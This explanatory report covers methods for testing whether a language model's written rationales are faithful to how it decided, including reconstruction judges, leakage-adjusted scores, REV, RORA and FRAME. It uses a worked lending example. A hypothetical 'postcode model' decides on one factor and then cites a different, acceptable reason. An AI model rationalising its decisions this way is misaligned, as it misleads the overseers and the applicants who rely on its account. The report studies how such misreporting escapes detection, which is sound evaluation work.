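| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

With 70 per cent of the middle steps missing, every judge still gave more than half the solutions a score of 3 or 4. The judges were better at detecting a false step than a missing one. When Mittal and Arike replaced a step with one that did not follow, the judges detected between 83 and 95 per cent of the replacements, though they also rejected 10 to 30 per cent of sound steps.

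Mittal and Arike suggest that judges mistake reasoning that reads coherently for complete reasoning. The scores can't show whether a judge worked out the missing steps or didn't notice they were missing. The test also covers only mathematics, uses one prompt per task, and takes its reference scores from one of the models being tested.

Newer models also have this problem. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine reasoning models mathematical solutions with a valid final answer and an obvious flaw in the argument. The models could solve at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems themselves. Yet the share of flawed solutions they marked down ranged from 25.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 74.5 per cent for human graders on an easier subset. All nine models did poorly when the flaw was a missing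 step, and the human graders were close to chance on those too. The models' written reasoning suggests they missed flaws because they often solved the problem first and then checked that the answer matched.

One solution claimed that a collection of 60 cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks, must contain 20 trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. According to Sun and colleagues, the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote, in which the trucks plus twice the trucks make 60. The solution comes close to this equation in words, so the case is less clear-cut than they present it. The graders also saw the answer, which a reconstruction judge does not. But the same tendency to fill in a writer's argument would also raise agreement in a cold reconstruction.

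In formal domains, the judge can be a theorem prover, which has no background knowledge. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated each step of a model's proof into logical notation and had a theorem prover check whether it followed from the premises cited. This method agreed with human experts on up to 98.8 per cent of steps. Language models acting as judges agreed with them on at most 87.2 per cent, even with a reference solution. A theorem prover cannot draw on knowledge of what lenders usually require, although the language model that does the translation could still add a missing premise.

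Loan rationales rarely translate into logic, so the usual control is a judge from a different model family, but models from different families still make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. After adjustment for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than others. In a second set of 349 models, average agreement was 42 per cent, and a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture 8. Most of the overlap therefore remains when the judge comes from a different family, and it grows as models become more accurate.

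Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to lending. They counted any departure from a human rating as an error, so an unusual human rating would make all the models look wrong together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question also picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Shared knowledge may not be the only cause. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset. Independent errors would predict fewer than one such item, but the paper notes that some items may just be harder than others.

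A judge from another family therefore needs its own case-only arm. Any rules and blind spots it shares with the producing model already raise its case-only score, so subtracting that score removes their effect. Researchers have built this arm in several ways. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs its prediction task in two phases to test whether people and language models predict better after seeing the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one predictor with explanations and another without. A person who answers twice may stick to their first answer, which would make the gain look smaller, but a model can give its second answer in a new context.

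The subtraction doesn't remove one kind of gap-filling. A judge reading a whole application may not think of the two-year rule until the rationale mentions fourteen months. The gain rightly includes what the rationale added for that judge, but the rationale only served as a reminder of a rule the judge already knew. The same sentence adds much less for an applicant who has never heard of the rule.

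### Whether the judge uses the rationale at all

Poché and colleagues give two possible explanations for a small gain. The rationale may contain little that the judge didn't know, or the judge may ignore useful information because it finds it easier to decide the case itself. Judges do sometimes ignore information they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), models that graded answers against a supplied reference tended to rely on their own knowledge when the reference contradicted it. Replacing the reference with one that matched the judge's beliefs almost eliminated the problem.

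One way to tell the explanations apart is to alter the rationale and see whether the judge's response changes. Zhang and Wu (2026) did this in *What Do Rationales Communicate?* In the systems they tested, one model answers a question from a set of passages and passes its rationale to a second model, the verifier, which gives its own final answer and judges whether the evidence supports it. In their main experiment, the verifier also saw the first model's answer, and the rationale changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

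The verifier might have copied that answer, so Zhang and Wu repeated the test without it on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They compared the original rationale with no rationale, a harmless paraphrase, and two kinds of corrupted rationale. One replaced a key name, date or place with a wrong one, and the other pointed to a different answer.

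| Rationale given to the verifier | Correct answers | Answers changed | Support judgements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 14% | 4% |
| Original | 68% | – | – |
| Harmless paraphrase | 66% | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong name, date or place | 63% | 13% | 60% |
| Points to a different answer | 60% | 22% | 50% |

The changes are relative to the results with the original rationale. Zhang and Wu call that rationale "faithful", meaning only that nobody had tampered with it. When they audited 100 such rationales across their three datasets, 11 contained errors they classed as unfaithful.

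The original rationale raised accuracy by 4 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance on 100 questions. It changed 14 per cent of the verifier's answers, but most of those changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. A larger gain can also include changes that cancel out. In the lending example, the 6-point gain could come from rationales that corrected 60 of the judge's answers and spoiled none, or from rationales that corrected 100 and spoiled 40, so a study should report both counts.

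Corrupting the rationales changed judgements of support much more than it changed answers. The verifier could often still find the answer in the passages, but it no longer judged the material as a whole to be sound. Part of this effect came from telling the verifier to check the rationale. In the main experiment, corruption changed between 34 and 55 per cent of support judgements with that instruction and between 10 and 22 per cent without it. A verifier can evidently read a rationale closely but hardly use it to choose an answer.

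Zhang and Wu scored the verifier's answers against the correct ones, not against the first model's answers, so these accuracy figures don't measure a gain in the sense used for the lender. If a rationale led the verifier to make the same mistake as the first model, the answer would be a failure under their scoring but a match in a cold reconstruction. The gain in agreement could therefore have been larger or smaller than 4 points.

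Their method can still be used here by adding an arm in which the rationale argues for the opposite verdict. If the judge's answers change, the judge is using the rationales, and a small gain from the real ones suggests that they contain little new information. If the answers don't change, the gain may be small because the judge makes little use of the rationales. Zhang and Wu found this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose support judgements changed in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases when they corrupted the rationale.

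### Why a zero gain need not condemn a rationale

A rationale with no gain is not necessarily worthless, because for many decisions there is nothing left to add. Any judge will expect a refusal for the applicant with no income and a recent bankruptcy, so no rationale can improve on the case-only arm. Poché and colleagues saw the clearest benefits from explanations on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where judges without explanations did worse.

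An average over easy and hard cases can therefore mislead. Suppose 750 of the lender's 1,000 applications are easy and 250 are hard.

| Applications | Matches from the case alone | Matches with case and rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 easy | 735 (98%) | 735 (98%) | 0 points |
| 250 hard | 145 (58%) | 205 (82%) | 24 points |
| All 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 940 (94%) | 6 points |

The overall gain of 6 points does not represent either the easy or the difficult applications. A lender that tested only the easy ones would conclude that its rationales add no information, even though the judge uses them to correctly predict many difficult verdicts that it would otherwise have got wrong. Dividing the gain by the largest gain possible above the baseline, here 6 points out of 12, gives a normalised gain, which makes results with high and low baselines easier to compare.

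The experimenter must not sort the applications by whether the judge got them right in the case-only arm, because a judge whose answers vary from run to run will do better on its past failures the second time, even if the rationale is blank. A separate run, a different judge or disagreement among human underwriters gives a safer measure of difficulty. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the producing model got wrong, because the judge can't succeed on these just by finding the right answer. This makes differences between rationales easier to see, but the resulting gain no longer applies to the lender's ordinary workload, so the experimenter should reweight it or report it separately.

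A zero gain is a bad sign when the cases are hard, the judge has been shown to respond to rationales, and the sample is large enough to detect a useful improvement. In that case, the rationales don't help the reader tell what the model decided, though they could still be true. For example, it could be true that the postcode mattered most, but that remark alone doesn't tell the reader which way the model decided.

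## Rationales that give the verdict away

Suppose the lender replaces each of its model's rationales with one of two sentences: "Refused because the applicant fails our criteria" or "Approved because the applicant meets our criteria". The judge who saw only the applications matched 880 of the 1,000 verdicts. With these sentences added, the judge matches all 1,000. The gain is 12 percentage points, the largest possible and twice the gain from the real rationales, although neither sentence contains a reason.

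A rationale has *label leakage* if it states or paraphrases the verdict, so that the judge can copy it. Subtracting the case-only baseline doesn't correct for this, because it removes only what the judge could work out from the application. The application doesn't state the verdict, so any agreement gained by copying stays in the result.

Good rationales often give the verdict away too. "Fourteen months of credit history, against a minimum of two years" doesn't mention a refusal, but any underwriter will infer one. To estimate how often this happens with explanations written by people, Hase and colleagues gave a language model each explanation without its question. The model recovered the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another, though some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had only three options. Hase and colleagues don't regard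 leakage as a fault in an explanation, but it makes matches harder to interpret, because a match looks the same whether the judge copied the verdict or followed the reasons.

### Hiding the verdict from the judge

The simplest remedy is to delete the verdict from the rationale. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that predicts users' search queries from their past behaviour. To test whether written reasoning helped, every occurrence of the target query in the rationale was masked.

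Masking the answer prevents literal copying but not paraphrase. The study by Hase and colleagues includes a question about what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. The model's explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Masking the answer, "exhaustion", would leave "exhausted" in place. A broader mask can remove too much. The one Mikhailov and colleagues used deleted some real reasons along with the statements of preference.

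The gap left by masking can also be a clue. If a masked sentence reads "The applicant [...] meet the minimum", the verb "meet" suggests that the missing words are "does not". *RORA* reports that models learned to exploit such clues in pilot experiments.

Another remedy is to disguise the verdicts. Poché and colleagues tested this by replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The judge had to learn what each label stood for from worked examples with explanations. The researchers also tested a deliberately useless method that explained each prediction by naming the predicted class. It outscored every other concept-based method they tested. Once the explanations had revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", the judge could classify new texts on its own. Banning class names from explanations would not fully solve this, because synonyms could reveal the same thing.

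Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline whenever a study disguises its labels. The lender's two empty sentences could serve the same purpose. If they score as well as the real rationales on a measure, a high score on that measure is no evidence that a rationale contains reasons.

### Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

Hase and colleagues left the rationales as they were and changed how they averaged the results. Their measure, Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS), has three steps.

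1. Give the judge each rationale without its case. If the judge recovers the verdict, the rationale counts as leaking (k = 1). Otherwise it counts as non-leaking (k = 0).
2. Calculate the gain separately for the two groups.
3. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight whatever its size.

Write 1[...] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. With x, r, v and J as before, and n₀ and n₁ for the number of cases in each group,

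LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × sum over cases with k = 0 of (1[J(x, r) = v] − 1[J(x) = v])

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) × sum over cases with k = 1 of (1[J(x, r) = v] − 1[J(x) = v])

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 900 of another lender's 1,000 rationales leak, and they raise the judge's agreement by 2 points. The other 100 don't leak, and they lower it by 10 points.

| Rationales | Cases | Gain | Change in matches |
|---|---|---|---|
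| Leaking | 900 | +2 points | +18 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | −10 points | −10 |
| All | 1,000 | +0.8 points | +8 |

The ordinary gain is +0.8 points, but LAS is ½ (2 − 10) = −4. The rationales that don't give the verdict away mislead the judge, but this doesn't show in the ordinary gain because there are so few of them.

Weighting the two groups equally makes LAS more sensitive to each case in the smaller group. One extra match among the 100 non-leaking cases would raise the ordinary gain by 0.1 points but LAS by 0.5 points. If every rationale leaks, n₀ is zero and LAS is undefined.

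More basically, the adjustment limits the weight of the leaking group but doesn't remove the leak from that group's gain. If the 900 leaking rationales all said only "refused" or "approved", the judge would match every one of those verdicts, and LAS₁ would be as high as possible. The test for leakage is also the same as the rationale-only arm. If the judge can infer the refusal from "Fourteen months, against a minimum of two years", the test puts that rationale in the same group as "Refused because the applicant fails our criteria".

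### The results from 2020

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare human explanations with those from four language model designs. The models used networks of about 220 million parameters and learned to explain from human examples, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Two of the designs used one model to both answer and explain, and the other two used one model to explain and another to answer. In each pair, the model wrote its explanations with an answer in view in one design, which Hase and colleagues call rationalising, and without one in the other. The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. "Judge's accuracy" is agreement when the judge sees both the question and the explanation.

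| Source of the explanations | Judge's accuracy | LAS | LAS in two repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11% | 14.73 | 15.46 and 16.16 |
| One model, answer in view | 92.31% | −1.31 | 0.32 and 6.33 |
| One model, no answer in view | 81.05% | −7.07 | −5.38 and −3.53 |
| Two models, an explanation for each possible answer | 88.53% | 10.32 | 7.24 and 13.43 |
| Two models, no answer in view | 82.21% | 3.76 | 1.82 and 2.46 |

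By accuracy alone, the single rationalising model explained its answers slightly better than people explained theirs, but its LAS was 16 points lower. Its LAS was negative, though the sign means little because the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4 points either side and both repeat runs gave positive scores. The model's LAS was well below people's in every run.

Explanations written with an answer in view outscored their counterparts in both pairs, and did so again on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The advantage didn't always hold across the two pairs of designs. On CommonsenseQA, the two-model design with no answer in view beat the single rationalising model in two of the three runs. The advantage within each pair still matters for faithfulness, because the single rationalising model wrote its explanation after answering. A post-hoc rationalisation can earn a higher adjusted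 score than an explanation written without sight of the answer.

The scores also depend on the judge. On SNLI, human explanations scored 4.31 with the usual judge, T5-Base, and −1.09 with RoBERTa-Large. Three of the researchers then judged 600 items themselves and recovered the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the judge could recover the answer from the explanation alone. LAS itself did not track the ratings well. Leaking explanations were rated only slightly higher than non-leaking ones, averaging 2.58 against 2.44 on CommonsenseQA and 3.21 against 3.02 on SNLI. This may be partly because the workers were instructed to rate how well an explanation supported the answer, not whether it was literally true. Even so, a lender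 that chose rationales by asking people which ones they liked could favour those that give away the decision.

Training against leakage had mixed results. Hase and colleagues rewarded models when the judge could predict the answer from the question and explanation together, and penalised them when it could do so from the explanation alone. For the single rationalising model on CommonsenseQA, leakage fell from 86 to 75 per cent and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. Only one of the four changes in LAS from this training was statistically significant, and it came from a different model on SNLI. Hase and colleagues warn that such training may also produce explanations that work better for the judge than for people.

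### Why the reader must have limits

Measures based on information promise a finer scale than counting matches, but the usual definition of information gives an odd result here. If the lender's model is deterministic, the application fixes the verdict. A reader with unlimited time and a copy of the model could compute the verdict from the application, so no rationale could tell that reader anything more about it. With X for the application, Y for the verdict and R for the rationale,

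I(R; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R) = 0 − 0 = 0.

By this standard, a careful explanation is worth no more than a blank page.

V-information, the quantity behind REV and RORA, avoids this result by counting only the information that predictors in a chosen set V can extract. Suppose an application comes with three years of bank statements, and the rationale gives existing repayments as 61 per cent of the applicant's income. The unlimited reader learns nothing from this figure because it follows from the statements, but a judge who can't reliably add up hundreds of transactions learns a good deal.

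*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to monitors, which are programs that check a model by reading its output or its chain of thought. An ideal monitor can do no better with the chain of thought than with the output, but a practical one may, because computation can make information easier to use even when it creates no new information in the ordinary sense.

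Limiting the reader doesn't solve the problem of leakage, since a limited reader can also copy a verdict. *Chart-RVR*, a 2025 study of models that answer questions about charts, illustrates the gap. *Chart-RVR* (2025) measures a rationale by how far it raises a second model's confidence in the correct answer:

Δ log P = log P(y | x, a) − log P(y | x)

Here x is the chart, a is the rationale and y is the correct answer. The formula has no term for leakage, so a rationale that only stated the answer could score as well as one based on a correct reading of the chart.

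### Measuring against a vacuous rationale

*REV* compares each rationale with a vacuous one, such as the statement that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. A useful rationale would add information, such as the fact that cold slows decay.

The researchers trained two evaluators to predict the answer. One, g′, sees only the vacuous statement b. The other, g, sees b and the rationale r. The score for one item is

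REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

A positive score means the rationale adds support for the answer, a score near zero means it adds none, and a negative score means it points away from the answer. The answer y can be the model's own, whether or not it is correct.

On ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA with fuller human explanations, vacuous rationales scored low on REV but high on LAS. People rated four kinds of real rationale for 230 of the questions, judging whether each justified the answer and how much information it added. REV ranked the four kinds in the same order as the raters did, while LAS reversed two of them.

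A higher REV score doesn't mean that a model answers more questions correctly. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-3 answered 77 per cent correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59 per cent correctly and averaged 0.99. Both models usually supplied new information in support of whatever answer they gave.

A bare statement of the answer should get no credit from REV, but in practice its score depends on how well the evaluator can extract the answer from the vacuous baseline. *RORA* reports that, on yes-or-no questions, "The answer is True" scored 0.147 on REV, while a list of relevant facts scored −0.038. The evaluator evidently could not always extract the answer from the baseline, so a plainer statement of it helped. Restating the question scored 0.436. REV's evaluator doesn't receive the question separately, as a human reader would, so a rationale can score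 well by repeating it.

### Making the judge ignore the leak

RORA aims to measure only the part of a rationale that doesn't leak. If R_L is the leaking part, the target is

S(R) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R without R_L)

where H again depends on a limited set of predictors. Since nobody can cut a sentence cleanly into leak and reason, the method trains a judge to ignore the leak.

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the verdict from the rationale alone. The researchers record which words it relies on across the whole dataset. They chose a weak model because it is more likely to pick up giveaway words than to follow an argument.
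2. A second model rewrites those words in several ways, once for each possible verdict, while the true verdict stays the same.
3. A judge trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on features whose connection to the verdict changes from one version to another.
4. The score is the judge's average log-probability for the true verdict, minus that of a second model that sees only the case.

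For example, the rewriting step might change the rationale "Fourteen months of credit history, against a minimum of two years, so we refuse" to end "so we approve", while still pairing it with a refusal. The judge then can't rely on the words "refuse" and "approve" and has to use the fourteen months. The rewriting model also sees the application, so it can often restore a flagged word that states a fact of the case, such as "arrears".

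The researchers tested RORA on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts to answer. One question asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale says that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. They compared four kinds of rationale: facts like these, the same facts followed by the answer, a vacuous statement (here, that he could ride a horse), and the answer alone.

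| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Vacuous statement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its leakage controls | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

The rows use different scales, so scores should be compared only within a row. Without the controls, adding "The answer is True" to the facts multiplied the score more than fivefold, and once the answer was there, including the facts made no difference. With the controls, adding the answer changed the score very little. LAS was undefined in two columns because every rationale leaked, and in the other two the vacuous statement scored higher than the facts.

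REV did better on ECQA's five-option questions, scoring the human rationales at 0.284, the vacuous ones at 0.013 and the bare answers at −0.010. A leakage control can therefore work on one kind of question and fail on another, and a lender's choice between two verdicts is closer to the kind on which REV failed.

RORA's agreement with people was better than REV's but still modest. Annotators rated how much model-written rationales for 229 questions added beyond the question and answer. The correlation with individual ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. The user must also choose RORA's settings, including the strength of its penalty. If the penalty is too weak, leakage affects the scores again. If it is too strong, all scores move towards zero, including those of good rationales.

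### A test that puts the bare verdict first

Chan and colleagues designed FRAME to test the measures themselves, and its first requirement is the reverse of leakage control. It has three requirements:

- The bare verdict, used as a rationale, should receive the highest score of any rationale.
- The score should stay about the same when a rewording keeps the meaning, and change when the meaning changes.
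- The score for the bare verdict should not depend on how good the producing model is at its task.

The first requirement follows because Chan and colleagues set out to measure consistency between rationale and verdict, and a rationale that just repeats the verdict "refused" is as consistent with it as possible. They treat leakage as a separate matter. No measure can pass both this test and RORA's, so researchers should state which property they want to measure before choosing how.

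Chan and colleagues found that none of the existing measures they tested met all three requirements. They attribute this to judges already trained on a great deal of other text, which makes it hard to tell the rationale's contribution from the judge's own knowledge. They tried a judge trained from scratch on only the producing model's decisions. It improved on the best existing measure for each dataset by an average of 41.7 per cent on the first requirement and 42.9 per cent on the third, with mixed results on the second. On e-SNLI, the version of SNLI with explanations, giving this judge the bare verdict raised agreement by 54.8 points, compared with 9.1 for an otherwise similar pretrained judge. Some of that difference is expected, because a judge that knows less has a lower case-only baseline and more room to improve.

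Chan and colleagues also tried this with people. To stop five annotators from using what they knew, they shifted every letter in the text by one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The gain from the bare answer rose from 51.6 to 71.6 points. This is a nearly pure case of leakage, because the annotators could copy an answer they couldn't read. The researchers note that one learns very little about anyone's reasoning from the bare verdict, and they conclude that research should move beyond consistency.

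### Looking for specific reasons

Some later studies check directly whether a rationale contains a reason. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which deals with explanations of answers about images, uses GPT-4o to list any information in the rationale that goes beyond the hypothesis. The rationale counts as informative if the list isn't empty. This catches a pure restatement, but a rationale can pass by adding one irrelevant detail, as in "Refused because the applicant, who lives in a flat, fails our criteria."

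*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) sets a stricter standard for language models that choose the better of two answers. The researchers plant an error in one answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the model's rationale for its choice. The rationale earns credit only if it identifies that error. It earns none for saying that answer A is more accurate or for pointing to a different error. Leakage can't raise this score, but whoever runs the test must know the right reason in advance. A lender could build test applications with a single planted defect, though real applications often have several.

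A study can also report leakage separately from other properties of a rationale. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures whether any step states a conclusion outright, how much information the rationale adds, and whether the rationale is enough to reach the answer without the question. According to the paper, an explicit conclusion in the middle of a chain of thought strongly influences the later steps and the final answer. The statement that leaks the verdict may therefore have helped to produce it, and masking that statement would then hide part of how the model reached its decision.

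Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the judge about an altered case, as Mayne and colleagues did. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also does this.

### What a perfect control leaves open

Even a control that removed all wording that reveals the verdict, while keeping every reason, would not show that a rationale is faithful. A rationale that cites fourteen months of credit history would pass even if the applicant's postcode had decided the outcome.

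In the experiments on REV, a model's rationales scored higher when it received the correct answer and explained it than when it chose an answer and then explained it, even though a rationale for a supplied answer can't report the model's own choice. On ECQA, the scores were 0.78 for supplied answers and 0.58 for the model's own, and the order was the same on the other three datasets. Some of the difference may arise because the model's own answers were sometimes wrong and so harder to support. In the tests of RORA, all the model-written rationales explained supplied answers, and GPT-4's scored highest.

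A formal result makes the limit precise for one kind of writer. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) considers a model that sees a mathematics problem X and a student's answer Y, and writes a chain of reasoning C about the misconception Z behind the answer. If the model has no other information about the student, then

I(Z; C | X, Y) = 0.

The text, however long, carries no information about the student's actual misconception beyond what the problem and answer provide. New observations, such as the student's working or another response, can add some.

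The lender could give a second model an application and the word "refused" and ask it for a rationale. By the same reasoning, that rationale could not add any information about whether the postcode or the credit history had decided the case. It might still mention the fourteen months and earn an excellent score on every measure described here. The lender's own model differs because its rationale might draw on the computation that produced the verdict, but if both models wrote the same sentence, they would get the same scores.

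## Why agreement does not identify the cause of the decision

The case against treating agreement as proof of faithfulness has four steps:

1. The judge's answer depends only on the judge and on what the judge sees, which is the rationale and sometimes the case.
2. Agreement compares that answer with the verdict. For a given judge, it therefore depends only on the cases, the rationales and the verdicts.
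3. A model that reports its real reasons and a model that makes up acceptable ones can produce the same rationales and verdicts for the same cases.
4. The two models then have the same agreement, so agreement can't show which of them reports its real reasons.

The first two steps follow from the procedure, and they hold for the judge's average agreement even if its answers vary from run to run. Only the third step needs defending.

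### Two models with the same records

Suppose a lender tests two models. The history model refuses anyone with less than two years of credit history, and its rationales cite the length of that history. The postcode model refuses anyone who lives in one of twelve postcodes. After refusing someone, it searches their application, starting with the credit history, for a weakness that the lending manual accepts as grounds for refusal, and cites the first one it finds. After approving someone, it cites the length of their credit history as a strength.

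Both models process the same 200 applications. Sixty of the applicants have short credit histories, and the same 60 live in the twelve postcodes, perhaps because people new to the country tend to rent there. Each model refuses those 60 and approves the other 140. For the applicant with fourteen months of credit history, both write "Fourteen months of credit history, against a minimum of two years". The two models' records are identical, so their agreement, case-only baseline, gain and leakage-adjusted scores are identical too. Using a better judge or a larger batch with the same overlap would not distinguish the models.

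In real batches, the applicants from the twelve postcodes are rarely exactly the ones with short histories. Suppose the next batch includes five applicants who live in those postcodes and have ten-year histories. The history model approves them, but the postcode model refuses them and cites something else, such as card debts that are high for the applicant's income. The records now differ, and an analyst who compared applicants with similar finances might notice that the postcode still predicts the verdict. Agreement scores don't reflect this pattern. A judge who reads about the card debts answers "refused", which matches the verdict, so both models can still score 100 per cent.

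Agreement can't confirm that the judge reasons in much the same way as the producing model, because a judge who refuses people for short credit histories agrees with both models. Chan and colleagues note that earlier studies implicitly assumed such similarity, and that assumption could justify inferring faithfulness from agreement.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

The postcode model depends on the distinction between normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines normative reasons as those that favour or justify an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, and motivating reasons as those that the person acting takes to favour the action and is guided by. An earlier version of the entry describes a character called Galahad, who acts on false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons explain what he does,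 but nothing justifies it.

With the postcode model, by contrast, the short credit history justifies the refusal under the lending manual but doesn't explain it. Like the impartial observer, the reconstruction judge works out which verdict the stated reason favours, and the answer is "refused" whether or not that reason guided the model. A language model may not have motives as people do, but the argument depends only on the difference between a factor that supports a verdict and one that determined it.

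People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. A stocking's knit or weave seems a more plausible reason to prefer it than its place on a table.

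Philosophers still dispute what this experiment shows about introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On that view, a shopper could describe their deliberation accurately without knowing that position affected their choice. This report defines faithfulness in terms of causes, so the shopper's account would be unfaithful even if it described the deliberation accurately.

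*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another experiment, from 2005, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. The experimenters knew which face each person had chosen, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. When the same researchers compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices, they found few systematic differences, so a reader would have had little basis for telling them apart. The reasons weren't necessarily pure invention, though. The paper also cites a 2021 study in which people's reports drew partly on internal evidence from the original decision, and misleading feedback had more influence when that evidence was weak.

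### Whether the text helped to produce the verdict

Causal reliance on the text needs its own proof, because a model can rely on its written reasons without being faithful, and the reverse. Write X for the case, R for the rationale and Y for the verdict. The probability that a model produces a particular rationale and verdict for a given case can be split in two ways:

P(R, Y | X) = P(R | X) × P(Y | R, X) = P(Y | X) × P(R | Y, X)

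The probability that a rationale and a decision occur together can be written as P(rationale) × P(decision | rationale), which describes a model that writes a rationale and then decides based on it. It can also be written as P(decision) × P(rationale | decision), which describes a model that decides and then writes a rationale to fit. The two products are equal by the definition of conditional probability, so either process can produce any pattern of records that the other can.

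Suppose a reasons-first model receives the same application many times. In 80 per cent of runs it writes about the short credit history, and then refuses 90 per cent of the time. In the other runs it writes about the steady income, and then refuses 40 per cent of the time. A verdict-first model given the same application refuses it in 80 per cent of runs. It then writes about the short history after 90 per cent of refusals and 40 per cent of approvals, and about the income in all other runs.

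| Rationale and verdict | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, refused | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Short history, approved | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Steady income, refused | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Steady income, approved | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

A judge who answers "refused" when the rationale mentions the short history and "approved" when it mentions the income will match 84 per cent of the verdicts from either model. The models differ only in how their verdicts would respond if someone controlled what the rationale said. If an experimenter made both write about the steady income every time, the reasons-first model would refuse 40 per cent of the time, while the verdict-first model would still refuse 80 per cent of the time.

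### How far a match should shift an opinion

Agreement can still be evidence of faithfulness if faithful rationales pass the test more often than rationalised ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong that evidence is:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | rationalised)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that a rationale is faithful by this ratio gives the odds after it passes. The table assumes a prior probability of 50 per cent and uses invented pass rates.

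| Faithful rationales that pass | Rationalised ones that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of faithfulness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51.4% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 48.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90.5% |

In the first row, a successful reconstruction barely changes the probability that the rationale is faithful. A failure would lower it more, to 33 per cent, because 5 per cent of faithful rationales fail compared with 10 per cent of rationalised ones. In the second row, a successful reconstruction slightly lowers the probability. This is a real possibility, because the judge used by Hase and colleagues did better with explanations written to fit a given answer.

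Testing more rationales can make up for a small ratio only if we know how often faithful and rationalising models pass. Suppose a model is either always faithful, with a pass rate of exactly 95 per cent, or always rationalising, with a pass rate of exactly 90 per cent. Then 95 passes out of 100 would favour faithfulness by about 5 to 1, and 950 out of 1,000 would almost settle the question. But nobody knows these rates for a given model and judge. They depend on many things besides faithfulness, such as how well the judge reads that model's prose, so either kind of model could score 95 per cent.

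Šekrst and Geld discuss a method that gives some idea of how weakly reconstruction can favour true descriptions. Researchers at Anthropic train one copy of a model to turn an internal state into an English description, and a second copy to turn the description back into a state. A description scores well if the rebuilt state is close to the original. Suppose the description is that the state responds to apologetic words and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state. If the second part were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt state, and the truth of the claim would not itself affect the score.

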